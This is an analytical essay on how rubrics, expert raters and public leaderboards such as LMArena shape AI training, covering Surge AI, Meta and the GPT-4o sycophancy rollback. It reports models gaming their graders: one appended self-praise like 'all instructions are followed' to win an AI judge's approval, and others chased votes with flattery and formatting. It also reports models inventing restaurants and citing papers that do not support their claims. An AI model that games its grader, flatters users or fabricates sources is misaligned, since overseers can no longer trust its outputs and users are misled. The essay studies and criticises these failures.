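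Meta trained a model on the experts' examples and used it to write the rubrics for training, rather than asking the experts to write one for every prompt. Surge AI (2025) left out this step in its account of the project and wrote that Meta used "human-written rubrics as reward signals".

Training raised the share of answers that met every criterion from 51.4 to 58.1 percent. Surge supplied both the test and much of the training material, so the rise from 37.4 to 40.3 percent on MultiChallenge, a public test of long conversations, is stronger evidence. The experiment shows that expert data can be useful, but it didn't include a version with ordinary raters, so we can't tell how much the expertise contributed.

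Surge reported larger gains in its June 2026 post. It used 1,000 expert-written prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria, and set aside a tenth of them for testing. On the test prompts, training raised the share of criteria a small model met from 57.9 percent to 73.4 percent. The model also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge. In one conversation, the model had correctly placed the volcano Olympus Mons on Mars, and many turns later the user placed it on Venus. The original model went along with the mistake in all four attempts, while the trained model corrected it every time. This suggests that rubrics can reduce sycophancy even without targeting it, though it is a single example that the company chose.

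Surge suggests its expert rubrics may explain why it matched Meta's gain with far fewer prompts. It also concedes that the comparison is "suggestive rather than controlled" because the two projects used different models and methods. Again, no group trained on rubrics from less skilled writers.

The two companies also reached different conclusions about partial credit. Meta's model scored 58.1 percent on AdvancedIF when it earned a reward only for meeting every criterion, and 53.6 percent when it earned a share of the reward for each one. Surge gives partial credit because weaker models rarely meet every criterion, and a model can't learn if it always scores zero. With partial credit, the model could learn from 82.7 percent of the tasks in one of Surge's simulated workplaces, up from 16.8 percent. Meta's model may also have scored higher without partial credit because AdvancedIF counts an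 answer as correct only if it meets every criterion.

### Can AI write the rubrics?

According to the notes for his Gradient Dissent interview, Chen thinks synthetic data, meaning training data written by AI, is often overrated. The strongest support for that view comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI judges on 1,147 pairs of answers, many of them chosen because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. AI judges that wrote their own rubrics picked the better answer about 58 percent of the time. Human-written rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. Adding human-written criteria kept helping, but the gains from adding AI-written ones shrank.

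The models were good at checking explicit instructions but often missed unstated needs. A walking tour for elderly people, for instance, needs rest breaks even if the user doesn't ask for them. *RubricRAG* (2026) describes a similar weakness in medicine, where AI-written rubrics captured some of the general intent but missed the detailed clinical criteria that human authors included.

Bad rubrics can be worse than none. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), an AI judge scored 87.0 on a set of general tests without a rubric, 78.5 when it had to write its own, and 87.2 with rubrics learned by a more elaborate method. Skywork, a conventional reward model, scored higher still at 90.3, so a model trained on comparisons still seems hard to beat for broad preferences. On precise instructions, however, the learned rubrics scored 81.9 and Skywork 64.1.

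These results are compatible with the medical experiment, though they look worse for AI-written rubrics. The AI judges in *RubricBench* had only the instruction. When the AI in the medical experiment had no reference answer, its rubrics also did worse than the doctors', by 2.8 points. Expert answers or examples close much of the gap, so a developer may need experts for a few thousand good examples and can leave the rest to a model, as Meta did.

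The source of the examples still matters. *OpenRubrics* (2025) describes a method in which a model compares the winning and losing answers in existing preference data and writes criteria that distinguish them. If the original raters preferred flattery, the method could turn that preference into an explicit rule.

Experts disagree with each other, as the emotion datasets showed. For *RubricBench*, two people wrote each rubric separately, and a senior reviewer then kept only the criteria they agreed on and removed subjective ones. This makes a rubric more reliable, but it also leaves out the kind of quality that Chen's moon poem was meant to illustrate. Surge cites the benchmark as evidence for expert rubrics, and it does support using them to judge clear requirements, but it provides little evidence about judging taste.

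### Models that learn to please the grader

Training can require applying an expert's rubric millions of times, so these experiments used an AI judge. A model can learn to get high scores from the judge without meeting the rubric. Early in Meta's training, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge wrongly gave them high scores. The researchers trained a better judge on the experts' decisions and added criteria against such self-praise and against answers that broke off mid-sentence. They report that these changes fixed the problem.

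Surge tries to catch such weaknesses before training. Whoever writes a criterion grades an answer by hand and checks that the AI judge gives the same verdict, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. Surge also judges answers with a different model from the one it trains. Its staff compared answers from before and after training and found no systematic decline in quality.

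These precautions are sensible, but they work best against tricks that people can recognize, such as self-praise. It would be harder to catch a model that learned to sound slightly more certain than it should because judges reward confidence. Experts can help with this only if they keep checking the finished answers, which costs far more than having them write the rubric once.

### How long human teachers stay necessary

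Chen told Lenny's Podcast that AI will need human teachers until it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly when it can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thought this was true "almost by definition", because a model that has not reached AGI still has something to learn. He expected AI to automate 80 percent of an average senior software engineer's job within one or two years, but thought each further step, to 90 percent and then 99, would take several more years. That put AGI a decade or decades away. Six months later he told Every that, depending on the definition, AGI could arrive within five years.

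The argument from definition fails because a model with more to learn can learn it from software tests, experiments or proofs instead of from people. Chen discussed with Every an OpenAI model that had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using sophisticated techniques from algebraic geometry. Chen, who once hoped to become a mathematician, said he did not understand the proof and had asked Claude and Gemini to explain it. Few raters could have graded the proof, but its correctness does not depend on their judgment.

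Human teachers will therefore probably become unnecessary in some fields long before others. Mathematics has proof checkers and programming has tests, but design has nothing comparable. Every's newsletter reported a study by Contra Labs and Lica World in which nine AI judges chose the better graphic. The best of them agreed with professional designers less than 55 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing if each choice was between two graphics. It is hard to tell how much an AI judge could improve on that without knowing how often the designers agreed with each other.

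## Quick public votes, flattery and expert leaderboards, 2025 to 2026

Developers and their customers also need to compare finished models, and the best-known method is a public vote. On LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the same formula that developers use to fit reward models, except that it scores each model as a whole rather than each answer.

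In December 2025, Chen told Lenny's Podcast that AI companies were teaching their models "to chase dopamine instead of truth". He blamed leaderboards like LMArena and the pursuit of engagement, which he had watched fill social media feeds with clickbait.

### From a quick vote to a worse model

Chen says leaderboard visitors skim two answers for a couple of seconds and choose the flashier one. A model can therefore climb the leaderboard by writing longer answers with more bold text, headers and emojis, even if it makes things up. He says business customers then ask why they should buy a model that ranks only fifth. Researchers told him they would get promoted only for improving their model's rank, though they expected this to make their models less accurate.

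The evidence for these steps is uneven. Surge has published no timings to support the two-second claim, and what Chen said about promotions rests on private conversations with unnamed researchers. The effect of length and formatting has better support. In September 2025, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* introduced a rival leaderboard and reported that its users had strong preferences about style, including length and formatting. Models that reason at length before answering did not consistently beat those that don't. Perhaps everyday questions rarely need the extra reasoning, or voters don't notice when it helps.

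### The audit of 500 votes

Surge AI made the same case in a post called *LMArena is a cancer on AI*. Its *Blog* dates the post to December 1, 2025, and credits the company's research team, not Chen. Surge reviewed 500 LMArena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them.

In one example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one has 117, so a baker who swapped one for the other would have either almost twice as much batter as the pan could hold or about half as much as it needed. The losing answer explained the difference. Anyone who knows school geometry could catch the mistake in a minute.

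Surge's 52 percent disagreement rate is harder to interpret than the cake pan example because Surge did not explain how it handled ties. With 500 votes, the margin of sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way. Two people choosing between the answers at random would disagree 50 percent of the time, so at face value LMArena's voters look no better than chance. But LMArena also lets visitors call a tie. If the visitor and the reviewer each picked at random among A, B and a tie, they would disagree 67 percent of the time, and 52 percent would be better than chance.

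It also did not disclose how it chose the 500 votes or whether its reviewers knew which answer had won. As with the GoEmotions audit, it left out how many people reviewed each item and how often they disagreed. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their raters on about 37 percent of comparisons, so much of the 52 percent could be ordinary disagreement.

The disagreement rate is also in some tension with Surge's argument, because random votes would produce a rate near 50 percent. Random votes would cancel out, as random labeling errors do, so Surge's argument requires voters to be consistently wrong in one direction. The rate could still be near 50 percent if voters reward accuracy on some prompts and style on others, but Surge would have to show this, for example by reporting the disagreement separately for votes that the longer answer won.

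Some of the disagreement may reflect different preferences rather than error. When jumploops shared the post on the forum Hacker News in January 2026, a commenter pointed out that LMArena asks visitors which answer "best fits your needs", and that some visitors may want entertainment. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues argue in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) that a single quality score can misrepresent users who want different things. If 60 percent of visitors want brief answers and 40 percent want detailed ones, a model that gives brief answers will rank first even though it is the wrong choice for those who want detail. These differences are a good reason not to count every disputed vote as a mistake, but they don't justify the vote on the cake pan.

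### Llama 4 Maverick and the correction for style

The clearest evidence for Chen comes from Meta, which tuned a model for these voters and was rewarded with their votes. In spring 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for chat reached second place on LMArena. When a user asked it the time, it replied with bold text, bullet points, emojis and flattery, but did not answer. Goedecke reports in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* that Maverick dropped to 32nd when Meta replaced the tuned version with the one it had released to the public.

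LMArena already knew that style affected votes. In 2024 it had introduced "style control", after the small model GPT-4o mini outranked Claude. The method adds a term to the formula that turns votes into scores:

log-odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

"Style" covers an answer's length and its number of headers, lists and similar formatting. The site estimates γ from the votes along with the scores. Suppose model A wins 60 percent of its votes against B, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that, its adjusted lead is 0.11, so it would be expected to win about 53 percent of votes if both models wrote in the same style. According to Goedecke, Anthropic's models rose after the change, while those of OpenAI and xAI fell.

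Surge dismisses such corrections, arguing that "you can't patch a broken foundation". This is partly right, because the adjustment removes only the average advantage of features that a program can count. It can't identify the votes in which a visitor chose a false answer, and flattery and unearned confidence are much harder to count than headers. But if visitors notice errors even some of the time, removing part of the effect of style makes the scores depend more on accuracy. The correction can also go too far, since some answers are longer because they are more complete.

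Goedecke thinks the problem is more basic than style. He asked LMArena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India, got two detailed answers that broadly agreed but stressed different things, and could not tell which was better. He suggests that people judge models more reliably when they are trying to get something done, such as fixing a program, because a flashy answer that doesn't work soon becomes annoying.

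### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) separately criticized how LMArena treats the companies that compete on it. They used more than 2 million comparisons from January 2024 onward, according to The Decoder. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, a model developer. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the team says it started the study after noticing that LMArena showed visitors Cohere's Aya Expanse model less often than proprietary ones.

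"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that LMArena let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. One company tested 27 before releasing a model that took second place. The two companies with the most data from the site had each received about 20 percent of it, while 83 openly available models shared about 30 percent. In an experiment, extra data from the site raised a model's performance on ArenaHard, a test that resembles LMArena, by up to 112 percent in relative terms.

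Private testing can inflate a score through luck alone. If a company enters 27 identical models, random variation in the votes will give them different scores, and the highest will typically exceed the true value by about two standard errors.

In its reply, Arena, the new name of LMArena, estimated this effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and noted that it shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive. It pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so the 112 percent gain is weak evidence about LMArena itself. It also argued that its policy, published in March 2024, lets every company test as many versions as capacity allows. It promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel.

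LMArena's reply deals well with luck. But LMArena also argued that any sizable gain must come from a substantially better model, which assumes that visitors prefer better answers. Chen disputes that assumption. If it is wrong, a company that tests 27 versions and keeps the one visitors like most may not have found its best model. If visitors prefer padded answers, fresh votes will confirm the padded model's lead.

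### The ChatGPT sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. It believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

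A calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer −1 and user feedback scores it +2. If the primary signal has 80 percent of the weight, the total is −0.4 and training discourages flattery. With equal weights, the total is +0.5 and training encourages it, even though neither score has changed.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". This supports Chen's view that quick approval is a poor guide and misses things careful judges notice. It is only modest support for relying on experts, though, because none of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style.

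Surge AI offered a different explanation in May 2026. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, it wrote that OpenAI's pursuit of first place on LMArena was a major cause of the episode. It quoted a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". Surge writes as if the memo came first and users' delusions followed "by spring". But based on an AP report that also cites the *Journal*, the memo appears to be the "code red" message that Altman sent in early December 2025. If so, he wrote it about seven months after the update, and it can't show what motivated the engineers in April.

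OpenAI's account does not mention LMArena. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that wants to win quick votes would also find thumbs-up data attractive, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to leave out an embarrassing motive. Surge had its own interest in the matter, because it was introducing a competing leaderboard. OpenAI itself admitted the role of thumbs-up data, and that is enough for Chen's general argument. Surge also claims that the "LMArena-winning ChatGPT" led in the worst cases to murder and suicide, but it gives no evidence that the leaderboard made the difference.

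In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough, because people can stay satisfied for a long time with a model that isn't good for them. When OpenAI removed its older models from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users protested because they found GPT-4o more personable than its successor.

### Antidote and Hemingway-bench

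Chen does not trust conventional benchmarks either. He said on Lenny's Podcast that many contain wrong answers, and that developers can easily train models for questions with a clear solution. He found it odd that models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still have trouble reading PDFs. He preferred to have physicists, teachers and programmers talk with a model about their own work, then check its equations or run its code.

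Antidote, the leaderboard that Surge launched in May 2026, follows this approach. Raters judge which answer a person would still be glad to have received a month later. They work in their own fields and use prompts from their own past, such as a programming problem they once got stuck on, so they often know how things turned out. They check citations and run code, and may spend hours on one answer. In one of Surge's examples, a model explaining how to repair dopamine receptors backed its claims with links to real medical papers, but raters who clicked them found that the papers were about something else. In another, a model recommended towns near Latham, New York, and invented most of the restaurants. A rater who lived in the area checked and caught this.

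Surge doesn't wait a month to see whether an answer helped, and openly describes expert judgment as a way to evaluate the long term "without waiting for it". The raters know how their old problem ended, but they did not act on the answers they are now comparing, so they are predicting which one would have helped. Hindsight may mislead them if it makes them favor the solution they found over another that would have worked. Surge could test their predictions by giving people one of two answers at random and asking a month later what came of it, but it has not reported doing so.

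Surge AI's *Benchmarks* listed 47 models on Antidote in November 2026. Claude Fable 5 led with 1099 points (95 percent interval 1085 to 1112). Its interval overlapped with those of the next six models, and by the usual Elo formula it would beat the seventh, Gemini 3.7 Flash, only about 53 percent of the time. These intervals measure chance variation in the sample, not whether the raters are right. Surge doesn't publish the number of raters or how often they agree, and a reader would need both to judge whether Antidote is more reliable than LMArena.

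The rankings also depend heavily on the kind of task, as two models on Surge's own tests show:

| Surge test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Antidote, everyday questions | 1091 points | 1055 points |
| Hemingway-bench, writing | 1073 points | 1047 points |
| DAYJOB: Healthcare, long professional tasks | 0.4% | 22.0% |
| DAYJOB: Finance, long professional tasks | 0.3% | 23.8% |

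Antidote so far covers only everyday use, so there is no contradiction here. But a hospital that chose a model by its Antidote ranking could choose as badly as one that used LMArena.

Hemingway-bench, which Surge AI launched in February 2026, ranks models by their writing. Surge had screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other professionals make more than 5,000 comparisons without knowing which model had written which text. They gave each text an overall score and rated eight qualities, including creativity, coherence and humor. Surge does not report how often the evaluators agreed overall.

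In one case, a user wanted a short story about going from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. One model used four metaphors in its first five sentences and ended the story years after college. Several judges all preferred the other story, but the AI judge of EQ-Bench, an automated writing leaderboard, preferred the overwritten one on almost every quality, including coherence. Chen had this kind of grader in mind when he told Every that some scoring system was probably awarding points for literary language. Surge found that the AI judge agreed with Surge's writers "as little as 43%" of the time, which is evidently the lowest figure it found, not an average.

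Llama 4 Maverick came second to last on Hemingway-bench, where judges complained of wordy, generic answers. It ranked second on LMArena, but Meta never released the version tested there, so the writers judging Hemingway-bench probably saw a different one.

### Engagement and the thirty-version email

Chen also worries about engagement outside leaderboards. He told Lenny's Podcast that he had spent half an hour going through 30 versions of an email with Claude's help. He sent the version that seemed perfect to him, then realized that it had hardly mattered. He asked whether people should want a model that always finds 20 more improvements or one that tells them to send the email and get on with their day. He expects companies to answer such questions differently, and their models to become more different as a result.

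The story doesn't show that anyone trained Claude to hold his attention. In the same interview he praised its developer, Anthropic, as the most principled of the AI companies. A model trained only to satisfy each request would also write a 31st version if asked. Finding evidence of engagement training would require checking whether a model keeps proposing changes nobody requested and whether its developer rewards longer conversations.

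The story also shows a gap in Chen's remedy. A professional writer might correctly prefer version 13 of the email to version 12, and each later version to the one before it, but together these judgments would train a model to waste half an hour of the user's time. To prevent this, raters would have to judge whether the whole conversation was worth having.
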